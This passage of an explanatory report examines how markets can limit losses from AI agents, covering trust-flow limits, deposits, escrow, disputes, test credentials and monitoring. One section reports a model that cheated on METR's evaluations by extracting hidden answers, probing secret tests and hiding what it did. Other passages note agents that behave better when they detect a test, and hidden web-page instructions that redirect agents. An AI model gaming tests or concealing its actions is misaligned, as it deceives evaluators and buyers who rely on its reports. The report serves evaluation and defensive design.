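|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Awaiting the buyer's report | 38, plus 12 reserved | 18, plus 12 reserved | 0 |
| After a positive report | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| After a neutral report, or none by the deadline | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| After a negative report | 38 | 18 | 0 |

After a bad purchase, a negative report permanently reduces the trust that led the firm to buy, including its trust in the broker that vouched for the seller, but it doesn't get the firm its money back.

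Fake agents don't help a cheat because every payment from an honest buyer has to cross a link from an honest agent to a dishonest one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, there are two such links, each worth 10, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any moment. The cheat may create ten thousand fakes and let them trust each other for 1,000 apiece, but the money still has to pass through those two links. Zhang and colleagues call this property cut-bounded exposure, because a cut in mathematics is a set of links that separates two parts of a network.

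The limit caps losses at any one moment, but they can still add up over time. Suppose the copper seller's prices are subtly wrong and buyers don't notice before the deadline. The contract treats their silence as a neutral report and restores the trust, so the seller can take another 20 in the next period. Each positive report also raises the limit by the value of the purchase, so after a hundred honest 12-dollar sales to the firm, the seller has 1,200 dollars of the firm's direct trust to exploit.

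### What AgentValve costs honest users

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of AgentValve, adding up to 10,000 fakes didn't change how much honest buyers could have at risk. Two simpler rules, which allowed larger payments to sellers with more positive reports or more sales, permitted 10,000 times as much. AgentValve's result follows from its design, and the simpler rules had no defence against fakes, so the comparison mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

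At the prices Zhang and colleagues assume for Ethereum, a buyer who already directly trusts a seller would pay between 4 and 21 cents in fees for each payment, which takes about three times the computation of an ordinary token transfer. Adding a positive report brings the total to between 6 and 29 cents. If the firm's agent made 20,000 ten-cent purchases in a day, it would pay at least 1,100 dollars in fees to buy 2,000 dollars' worth of data. It could instead pay a seller 10 dollars in advance for a hundred prices, but then it would risk 10 dollars at a time instead of ten cents. A blockchain with lower fees would reduce the problem.

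AgentValve also rejects many honest payments when few agents are connected. Zhang and colleagues built a test network from real transfers between the owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum, optimistically assuming that every transfer had satisfied its sender. Only 1.8 percent of possible buyer-seller pairs had any path between them. The researchers then tried payments of up to about $12 between 100 connected pairs.

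| Maximum links per path | Maximum paths per payment | Payments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 50% |

In a simulated network with 8,192 agents and many more links, the loosest of these settings allowed every payment. AgentValve may therefore suit a mature market much better than a new one, where buyers most need help judging strangers.

Allowing longer paths lets an attacker destroy more trust. A malicious buyer can purchase something from an honest seller and then report it as bad, which destroys trust between honest agents along the whole path. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trust destroyed is at most the amount the attacker has paid to honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum path length. With paths of up to six links, each dollar paid can destroy up to 5 dollars of trust, and with ten links, up to 9. The attacker may get useful goods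 for that money, so the attack can cost less than the amount paid. A malicious buyer can also pay and never report, which makes the trust unavailable until the deadline.

Newcomers have no paths, so they depend on a few initially trusted members called trust roots. A new buyer can make its first payment through a root. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust from a root. An honest seller must therefore pay 12 dollars to sell 12-dollar copper prices to strangers one at a time, and 120 dollars to serve ten new customers at once. A rival could buy the first price, report it as bad and wipe out the trust the seller had paid for, although the seller would keep the 12 dollars from the sale.

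The fee makes quick fraud unprofitable, since a cheat who pays 12 dollars to join and steals 12 only breaks even. But each root can grant only a limited amount, and a rush of applicants could use it up and leave honest sellers waiting.

All of this assumes that the roots are honest. Whoever sets up the contract chooses the roots and decides whom they trust at the start, a power much like that of choosing EigenTrust's pre-trusted raters. A dishonest root could begin with large amounts of trust in its accomplices, and new buyers who relied on that root would have no dealings of their own to warn them.

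## Abandoned identities, deposits and recourse

AgentValve's fee for new sellers guards against whitewashing, which is easy on open registries. An agent that sells a hundred invented copper prices at 12 dollars each takes in 1,200 dollars. Its operator then needs only a new wallet and another registration to start again with a clean record.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) works out how much trust is possible when names are free. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. In each round, some members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

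If members can't change names, punishing whoever cheated in the previous round is enough to keep nearly everyone cooperating, but if new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by taking one. Members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one accidental error would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues. Established members cheat them some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it because they will be treated well later. A member who cheats and changes names has to pay the dues again, so it isn't worth doing. When the market is large and mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is

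1 − *α* / (2 − *α*)

where *α* is the share of members who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the market loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would yield, and if a fifth leave, 11 percent. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers bear the cost, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have come back.

Dues can take the form of extra risk. Friedman and Resnick cite players of a card-trading game who expected a newcomer to send his card first and trust the veteran to send one back. A new data seller could deliver before being paid. In their model, having newcomers take this risk is better than limiting them to small deals, because the veteran gains what the newcomer loses, whereas nobody gains from a deal that doesn't happen.

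### When it pays to steal and start again

Dues deter theft only if they cost the agent more than it would gain by stealing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between honesty and theft for an agent whose reputation brings it business. A better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose if it steals, but it also gives the agent access to more of other people's money.

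| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| *F*, *M* | How good the reputation is, and how much recent evidence supports it (each from 0 to 1) | High |
| *v* | Money the agent handles in a period, which rises with *F* and *M* | 10,000 dollars |
| *f* | Honest fee, as a share of *v* | 2% |
| *θ* | Share of *v* the agent could steal | 50% |
| *κ*ᴿ | Direct cost of restarting | 50 dollars |
| *c* | Cost of doing this period's work well | 0 |
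| *β* | Value today of a dollar earned next period | 0.99 |
| *κ*ˢ | Deposit the agent forfeits if it steals, as a share of *v* | 0 |
| *a* | Cost per period of holding a dollar of deposit | 1% |

If the holding cost is proportional to the deposit, a one-off theft pays when

(*θ* − *f* − (1 − *a*) × *κ*ˢ) × *v* − *κ*ᴿ + *c* > *β* × (*V*honest − *V*restart)

The left side is what the agent gains now by stealing instead of working honestly, and the right side is what it loses later by doing so. *V*honest is the value, from the next period on, of keeping the old reputation, and *V*restart is the value, over the same periods, of starting again.

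The figures in the last column are invented to show how the condition works. By stealing $5,000, the agent gains $4,750 after subtracting the $50 restart cost and the $200 it would have earned honestly. It then goes without income while it rebuilds its reputation, which loses it about $3,600 at today's value if rebuilding takes 20 periods and about $5,150 if it takes 30. Theft is profitable only if rebuilding takes 27 periods or fewer.

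If a theft is profitable once, it is profitable to repeat. An operator who stole, spent 20 periods rebuilding and stole again, indefinitely, would have an income with a present value of about 26,000 dollars, compared with 20,000 for one who stayed honest forever.

A good reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Gatta and colleagues find that when reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, more business favors honesty if *θ* is smaller than *f* / (1 − *β*) and theft if it is larger. In the illustration, an extra dollar of business is worth 2 dollars to an agent that stays honest forever and 50 cents to one that steals, so growth strengthens the case for honesty. If the operator discounted the future by 5 percent a period instead of 1 percent, the honest value would fall to 40 cents, and theft would become more tempting as the agent's business grew.

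An agent that steals may not need a new name afterwards. Under the beta formula, if a seller with 1,000 good sales robs one large customer, its score falls only from 0.999 to 0.998. Gatta and colleagues show that theft is generally more attractive when a well-established agent can keep part of its reputation afterwards than when it has to start from nothing. A registry should therefore suspend or wipe the record of an agent that has provably stolen, rather than just average in one more bad outcome.

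### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit gives the agent's operator something to lose immediately. The smallest deposit that makes theft unprofitable within a single period, as a share of the money handled, is

(*θ* − *f* − *κ*ᴿ / *v*) / (1 − *a*)

With the illustration's figures, this is 0.475 / 0.99, or 48 percent. The operator would have to lock up about 4,800 dollars.

This threshold leaves out the future income an agent loses by replacing its old identity with a new one. Including that loss makes the required deposit much smaller.

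| Periods without income after a restart | Future income lost, with no deposit | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,800 dollars |
| 10 | 1,900 dollars | 3,200 dollars |
| 20 | 3,600 dollars | 1,400 dollars |
| 30 | 5,150 dollars | None |

In one of Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, the one-period formula gives 61 percent, yet a deposit of 30 percent was enough to make honesty the better choice at every level of reputation. A registry that knows how long rebuilding a reputation takes can therefore require a smaller deposit. But the threshold also leaves out *c*, the cost of good work, which a thief saves. If good work is expensive, a 48 percent deposit is too small to make honesty the better choice within the period.

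Both calculations assume that a thief always forfeits the deposit. The one-period deposit rises to 97 percent of the money handled if the registry proves only half of all thefts, and to nearly twice the money handled if it proves a quarter.

Delay causes a similar problem, because a deposit has to cover everything an agent can take before somebody stops it. In the forum discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, a developer describes a system in which anyone may challenge an agent's work for 24 hours, or 48 when the blockchain is busy. If the agent in the illustration handles 10,000 dollars an hour, it could steal 120,000 dollars in those 24 hours, but its deposit is 4,800 dollars.

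Somebody also has to decide whether a theft occurred. Friedman and Resnick prefer a plain entry fee because, unlike a deposit, it doesn't require a central authority to judge misconduct. The system in the forum avoids a judge by having the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of a computation, which the blockchain then checks. This can settle whether a program ran correctly, but not whether a market report was good.

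### Why deposits favour rich operators

An entry fee has its own drawback because people value money differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a dollar matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. A poor member expects to stay ten rounds and earn at most 10. A rich member can gain 1 by cheating, so deterring him would take a fee of roughly 100, which would keep the poor member out.

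A deposit proportional to an agent's business is fairer, because small agents put up less and honest ones eventually get it back. But locking up money costs some operators more than others. At 1 percent a period, a 4,800-dollar deposit costs 48 dollars, about a quarter of the example agent's 200-dollar fee. An operator who has to borrow at 5 percent would pay 240 dollars and lose money on honest work that a richer competitor could still do at a profit.

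Gatta and colleagues suggest reducing this burden by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses. Some of these assets are hard to sell, so they compensate a victim poorly.

Large deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. In Gatta and colleagues' model, better work earns an agent more business later. If each extra dollar of business requires a larger deposit, that business is worth less to the agent, so it puts less effort into its work. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

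### Selling a good name

All the figures for rebuilding apply to a thief who earns a new reputation, but he might buy one instead. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can sell it, and its record transfers to the buyer.

In the illustration, an honest buyer who would otherwise spend 20 periods without income could pay about 3,640 dollars for an established identity. A buyer who planned to steal 5,000 dollars immediately could pay more. The highest offer for a retiring operator's identity may therefore come from someone who intends to ruin its reputation. A market in identities also weakens the penalty for theft, even where rebuilding takes 30 periods, because a thief who can buy a replacement for less than 4,800 dollars still profits from the theft.

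Friedman and Resnick cite a 1999 model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones. These sales make a name less informative but not worthless. Sellers in the model can't choose how well they perform, so it doesn't cover someone who buys a name and then deliberately cheats.

When someone sells an ERC-8004 token, the blockchain records the transfer, and a cautious customer can discount everything the agent did before that date. But an operator can also hand over the secret key, or sell the company that owns it, without leaving a transfer on the blockchain. A deposit offers better protection in these cases if the contract keeps it locked to the identity, because any new owner then has something to lose from the first day.

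### Holding the payment until delivery

Escrow reduces how much an agent can steal, because a third party holds the buyer's money until the work is done. If escrow cut *θ* in the illustration from 50 percent to 10 percent, the gain from theft would fall to 750 dollars, and four periods without income would be enough to deter theft.

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft Ethereum standard, put the money in a contract on the blockchain. Suppose the firm's agent orders a 200-dollar report on copper mines:

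1. The agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator, who will judge the result.
2. The agent and the seller agree on the price, and the agent pays 200 dollars into the contract.
3. The seller submits a reference to the finished report, such as its hash.
4. The evaluator accepts the report, and the contract pays the seller, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the firm.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

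Once the money is in the contract, the firm can't withdraw it on its own, which protects a seller who has started work. Whether the seller is paid then depends largely on the evaluator. The standard allows the buyer to be the evaluator, so the firm could read the report, reject it, and keep both the report and the 200 dollars. An evaluator in league with the seller could approve a blank page. If the evaluator goes offline, the seller loses its fee, however good the report was. The standard has no appeal or arbitration, and Crapis and colleagues suggest that buyers check an evaluator's reputation or require a deposit from it for valuable jobs. Reputations and deposits have the same problems for evaluators as for sellers.

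The draft requires a payment to fail if the price has changed since the buyer agreed to it, but the payment function in its sample code doesn't check for this. A seller could raise the price just before the money moved, up to the amount the buyer had allowed the contract to take.

Escrow suits a 200-dollar report better than a ten-cent purchase. An escrowed job takes about five blockchain transactions. If each costs as much as posting a review on Base, the total is about 1.4 cents, or 14 percent of the ten-cent purchase. Escrow can return only the price of the job. If the firm's agent publishes a false figure from the report, readers who trade on it have no claim on the 200 dollars.

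### Disputes and insurance

A party that escrow doesn't protect can turn to arbitration or a court, where it has to prove what the two agents agreed to. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), launched in June 2026, is meant to supply that proof. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the seller's terms and computes their hash before it pays. If the hash matches the one the seller quoted, the payment goes ahead with the hash attached, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recompute the hash to show which terms applied. The terms may name the governing law and a way to settle disputes.

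The American Arbitration Association stands to gain if agents' contracts send disputes to it, but its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges limits to LCP. The protocol proves what the terms were but doesn't make them enforceable, and it doesn't deal with model mistakes or whether an agent had authority to agree. The Association argues that contract law can already handle much of the rest, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for American state laws, provides for contracts between electronic agents even when no person has reviewed the terms.

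Cost is the larger obstacle. Suppose the firm's agent wastes its 2,000-dollar daily budget on worthless prices from 40 sellers. The firm has 40 claims of 50 dollars each, and a clerk paid 30 dollars an hour would earn the full value of a claim after working on it for an hour and 40 minutes. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an early draft of the protocol, says that disputes after the event are uneconomic for large numbers of small payments, and suggests checking deliveries before or around payment instead. The IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft with an April 2026 expiry date, proposed a procedure that software could follow without people, which would make small claims cheaper to bring.

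Insurance could compensate victims without tying up so much money. If one agent in 200 stole 5,000 dollars in a given period, the expected loss would be 25 dollars per agent. An insurer could charge somewhat more than that and still undercut the 48 dollars it costs to hold a deposit. But a thief loses nothing when the insurer pays his victims. The insurer would have to recover the money from him or refuse to cover him again, and it can't do either without knowing who he is.

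### Whom the penalty reaches

Gatta and colleagues assume that an agent weighs future income against immediate gain. An AI agent may not, because the model that runs it doesn't own the deposit and may not remember losing one. In Erlei and Meub's simulated market, the sellers' instructions mattered more than reputation. It is safer to assume that a penalty changes an agent's behavior only through a person who minds paying it and can rewrite the agent's instructions, replace its model or switch it off.

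How well this works depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Who bears the forfeited deposit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator told the agent to steal | The thief | Deters theft if the deposit is large enough |
| The operator ran a badly tested agent | The careless operator | Encourages testing |
| An attacker took over an honest operator's agent | The operator | Encourages better security but doesn't deter the attacker |
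| The operator had stopped paying attention | The operator, who may not notice | Can compensate the victim but doesn't stop the agent |

The last case resembles that of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer and kept running for days after the offending post. A deposit could have given the maintainer some compensation if the contract paid forfeited money to victims. The forum on De Rossi and colleagues' standard includes one such design, in which the client receives the agent's deposit only if two of three reviewers agree.

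Tying an agent to a liable principal reduces the incentive to steal much more than a moderate deposit does. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, such as an entry in ERC-8004, from an economic identity, the person or company that bears the consequences. If a record of the theft is attached to every later agent the operator runs, the operator can't rebuild a reputation and forfeits all future income, worth 19,800 dollars in the illustration. Even if registries recognised a returning thief only one time in four, and an unrecognised thief lost nothing, the expected loss would be 4,950 dollars, slightly more than the 4,750 gained from the theft. A victim could also sue the operator for the stolen money.

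Several companies sell or promote ways to make this connection. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof that lets a service ask who authorised an agent's actions. The answer is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. A company can also be abandoned, much as a wallet can. If a fraudster forms a new company for each agent, every agent has a legal person behind it, but suing those companies would still not be worthwhile for the victims.

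Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to prevent whitewashing without revealing names. An intermediary checks a person's true identity and certifies only one pseudonym for that person in each market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. They compare it to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer can't read. A cheat who ruins this pseudonym's reputation can't replace it unless he borrows someone else's identity. For agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator and cover every agent he runs, because otherwise he could escape a bad reputation by starting a new agent.

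A victim still can't sue an operator known only by a pseudonym, so that operator would also need to put up a deposit. The public feed could accept price notices from an anonymous publisher on those terms, but readers who lost money on a false notice could recover only a share of the deposit.

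## Grounding reputation in tests and evaluations

A forfeited deposit can compensate a bad agent's victims, but it comes too late to help a buyer choose an agent. A new seller of copper prices has no track record, and an established seller's record may not include the failure that matters most. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 sales, a record of 1,000 sales has a 90 percent chance of containing no sign of it. Testers can create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it, for example by giving the agent a web page that contains a hidden instruction to change the price.

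### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose the seller completes 300 test tasks without a failure. An agent that fails one task in a hundred would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300). The tester can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the seller's failure rate is below about 1 percent. An agent that takes a million actions a day could pass this test and still fail nearly 10,000 of them.

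To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with the same confidence, a tester needs this many trials without a failure:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out | Failures still possible at a million actions a day | At the firm's 20,000 purchases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
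| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 every five days |

A clerk who spent a minute checking each result would need 5,000 hours for the 300,000 trials in the last row, which would cost 150,000 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 474,000. Software can compare copper prices with an exchange's published figures for almost nothing, so a test this large is feasible for an agent that sells prices, but much less so for one that writes market reports.

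The trials also have to differ. If an agent handles a given task the same way every time, running 30 tasks ten times each counts as only 30 trials, which can rule out failure rates above about 10 percent but not lower ones.

Testers need far fewer trials if they know which situations are dangerous and how often they arise. Suppose the seller fails only when it reads a page with a hidden instruction, and one page in 1,000 contains one. If it passes 300 trials that all use such pages, it fails in less than 1 percent of those cases, so its overall failure rate is below one in 100,000. But the agent may have another weakness that nobody thought to test. An attacker who finds an instruction that works can also raise the failure rate by putting it on every page the agent is likely to read.

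### What a test credential has to state

A tester can sign a test result so that the agent can show it to relying parties as a credential. The result means little without its details. A usable credential for the copper seller might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent tested | The model's exact version, a hash of the instructions, and a list of tools and data sources |
| Permissions during the test | Read web pages and quote prices, but make no payments |
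| Tasks | 300 price requests, 100 of them with a false price planted in a source |
| Result | No failures, so a failure rate below 1 percent overall and 3 percent with planted prices, at 95 percent confidence |
| Cheating | None found; the tester would have counted it as failure |
| Earlier attempts | Two, with their results |
| Tester and payer | A testing company, paid by the seller's operator, which could not edit the result |
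| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as anything in the first two rows changes |

The permissions matter because an agent that is safe when it can only read may not be safe when it can spend. In the forum discussion of the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant distinguishes services that only return data from agents that act with someone else's authority. Checking that the data are right is enough for a data service, but a tester should also check that an agent with delegated authority stays within its limits.

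The credential has to list earlier attempts because an operator could otherwise repeat a test until the agent passes. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once if its operator can run the test 20 times. An operator can still rehearse in private, so the tester should use tasks the operator hasn't seen.

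Any change to the model, instructions or tools can make a test result obsolete. Repeating the full test after every small change would be expensive, so an operator may prefer to run a shorter one and compare the results with the previous version's. A short test detects only large changes. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that an agent's success rate has dropped from 95 to 90 percent, a tester needs about 435 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions do the same tasks. If a credential remains valid after an update because of a 50-task check, the credential should include that information.

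### Agents that game the test

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it then tried to hide what it had done.

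The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

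*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same model scored a record 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats on tasks and fabricates research results. A registry that listed only the benchmark score would omit the finding that matters more to a buyer, because an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may also take them when handling a customer's money.

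METR's post also shows why a credential should state who could influence the result. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post. Later, in November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

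A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose an agent fails 5 percent of real tasks and undetected tests, but never fails a test it detects. If it detects 90 percent of tests, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it detects 99 percent, the chance is 86 percent. Making tests harder to tell from real work, for example by having an ordinary-looking customer place some of the orders, is more efficient than adding more trials of the same kind.

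### Re-running a sample of the work

A checker can also rerun a job after an agent has delivered the work. A participant in the forum discussion by De Rossi and colleagues suggests rerunning only a random sample of outputs. A 5 percent sample adds about 5 percent to the computing required. Like random checks on published items, sampling is much better at catching repeated cheating than a single valuable fraud.

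The forum project AgentChain re-runs work only when somebody objects to it. It settles the dispute by narrowing the disagreement to a single step of the computation. Each round makes the disputed part eight times smaller, so 11 rounds are enough for a computation of four billion steps.

This only works if the same input always produces the same output. A language model's output is usually partly random, and small rounding differences between machines can also change it. An operator can prevent most of this variation by keeping the settings constant. Otherwise the checker has to judge whether two different answers mean the same thing, which is no longer a mechanical comparison.

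The checker also needs the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. These models are closed, so an outsider can't run a private copy and can only send the same request to the company that hosts the model.

Even an exact match doesn't show that the work was good, since a model that misreads a table of copper prices will probably misread it again.

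### Hardware proof of which software ran

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove which software is running inside it. When the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A buyer can compare this hash with the one in the seller's test credential. If they match, the software now running is the one that passed the test.

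Marlin, a company that offers this service to agent developers, says that nobody who controls the host machine, including the operator, can alter the code in the sealed area or read its data. Buyers who rely on this claim have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

Each vendor has its own format for such proofs, which makes them hard to compare. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, an open specification for them, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. According to OPAQUE (2026), a confidential-computing company that helped develop it, a TRACE record shows what software ran, which policies governed it, what kinds of data were involved and which tools the agent used. OPAQUE notes that a company can have a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and still be unable to prove that it ran the model unmodified.

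OPAQUE's chief executive goes further and claims that TRACE can prove what an agent did. It could prove that the copper seller called its price tool at 10:35, but not that the price was right or that the call was sensible. The proof also covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If the seller's program sends its questions to a model on another company's computers, the proof from the seller's chip covers the program but not the model. The company that hosts the model would have to supply its own proof. Many agents depend on three families of closed models, so hardware attestation will be of limited use until the companies that host those models offer it.

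### Monitoring real work

Continuous monitoring measures an agent's real work, so it avoids the problem of artificial tests. It can also produce evidence quickly. An agent that takes a million actions a day completes 300,000 in just over seven hours, while the firm's purchasing agent would need 15 days. But every failure affects a real customer, and someone has to pay to check the results. Checking prices is cheap, but checking anything that needs an expert is expensive.

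Many operators would have trouble monitoring their agents. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 provide detailed records of their actions, while 12 either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a limit.

Monitoring can also help detect an operator who passes a test with a good model and then serves customers with a cheaper one. Suppose the tested model gives a characteristic answer to certain questions 90 percent of the time, and the cheaper model does so 60 percent of the time. A checker could mix 20 such questions into ordinary requests and flag the operator if 15 or fewer get the characteristic answer. This rule would catch a complete switch 95 percent of the time and wrongly flag an honest operator 4 percent of the time.

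An operator who switches models for only a tenth of requests is much harder to catch. The rate of characteristic answers drops from 90 to 87 percent, and the checker needs about 1,200 questions for similar accuracy. An operator who recognises the questions can also send them to the better model. Since a routine update to the same model can change its answers, the buyer should treat an alarm as a reason to ask for a new test, not as proof of fraud.

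### Matching the check to the decision

One of these checks is worth paying for if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by more than its price. An expert review that lowers the chance of a 10-million-dollar loss by one percentage point is worth up to 100,000 dollars. If the firm is buying a copper price for 12 dollars and won't publish it, a one-dollar check has to prevent a bad purchase at least once in every 12 purchases. Ethereum's version of the ERC-8004 standard also calls for stronger checks as the value at risk increases, with examples ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

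Chishti and colleagues propose having software make this choice. AgentReputation ranks the checks in an agent's record by how much they reveal and how hard they are to fool. In their example, automated code analysis ranks below running tests on the code, and both rank below a review by experts who try to break it. A "policy engine" then uses these rankings to decide which agents may take a job, what deposit they need and how closely someone should check their work.

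In the example of the 10-million-dollar security audit, the agent with the long debugging record has also done ten audits, but only automated scanners checked them. The policy engine can reject this agent or require a larger deposit, while the rival agent with expert-reviewed audits needs only the standard deposit. If the chosen agent later turns out to have cheated, the engine requires stricter checks on that agent's next jobs.

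Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation but report no experiment with it. A ranking doesn't show how many automated tests are worth one expert review, and they list measuring the strength of checks as an open problem. They expect agents to adapt to familiar tests, and some to collude with the people or programs that check them. To counter this, they propose generating new test tasks as needed and assigning checkers at random.

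### ERC-8004's Validation Registry

ERC-8004 has a Validation Registry for independent checks, in addition to its registries for identities and reviews. Under the draft on Ethereum's site, the agent's owner or operator submits a request that names a validator and says where to find the evidence. The validator responds with a number from 0 to 100, which can mean pass, fail, or something in between, and may update it later. Anyone can read the responses or request their average.

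This design lets an agent's operator choose the validator. Each request leaves a permanent public record, so a buyer can see whether an operator tried several validators before one gave a good score. But the standard leaves it to others to reward or penalise validators. QuickNode (2026) warns that a validator who gives every agent between 95 and 100 provides little information. It adds that nobody can audit the basis for a "safety" score unless the request links to a definition of the test. Otherwise, a validator could measure how cheaply an agent works and publish the result as a safety score.

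The Validation Registry does not appear to be in use on the main chains. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) reported in late April that it ran only on test networks while the registry's designers finished the hardware attestation procedure. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on Ethereum, BSC or Base by 13 May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) listed only the other two registries when describing its own ERC-8004 deployment.

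The company Nillion announced in February that it had launched a validation service for ERC-8004 agents on its own Ethereum-based network. Under the service's rules, anyone can request a check, not just the agent's owner, so a sceptical buyer could order a test. However, the announcement's instructions for trying the service use Nillion's test network.

### What developers disclose

Buyers who look for existing test results will often find none. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the developers of the 30 agents they studied had made public by the end of 2025.

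| Published information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety document about the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |

The four agents with their own safety documents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them, but buyers can't use results they can't see. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did no testing of their own. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

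Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, says in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent they build on it. A model that refuses dangerous questions in conversation may still misuse a payment tool, because the risk also depends on the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

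Responsibility for testing the whole agent is often unclear. For example, companies use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents on HubSpot's platform. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot had an outside company try to break into its system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. A credential based on that test would include the tester's name but almost none of the other fields a buyer needs.

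The Index covers well-known, general-purpose agents. An obscure agent that sells copper price data probably discloses even less, although its narrow task makes it easier for a buyer to test.

### Commercial ratings

Commercial registries offer to do this assessment for buyers. In April 2026, SecureAuth (2026), which sells identity-security software, opened its Agent Trust Registry to the public. The registry covers widely used business agents and provides a trust score, information about identity and governance, and advice on safe use for each. SecureAuth calls the registry free, independent and vendor-neutral.

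SecureAuth's announcement mentions a "consistent security framework" but doesn't explain what SecureAuth tests, how it weighs the results or how uncertain the scores are. A buyer can't tell from it whether a ten-point difference between two agents is meaningful, or whether SecureAuth ran the agents or only read their documentation.

The announcement also promotes Agentic Authority, SecureAuth's platform for controlling risky agents, and describes it as the technology behind the registry. A low score for a popular agent gives companies using that agent a reason to buy the platform. This doesn't show that the scores are biased, but "vendor-neutral" is a generous description when SecureAuth sells a product to control the risks it rates. If developers paid for the ratings instead, the rater would have an incentive to be lenient, as with "know your agent" checks.

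The best evidence for a rating would be that highly rated agents later cause fewer incidents, but showing this takes a lot of data. If 1 percent of highly rated agents and 3 percent of poorly rated ones had a serious incident in a year, a study would need about 770 agents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A directory of widely used business agents may never include that many, so buyers have even more reason to insist that a rating company publish its method and the test results behind each score.

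## Admitting, limiting and stopping agents at machine speed

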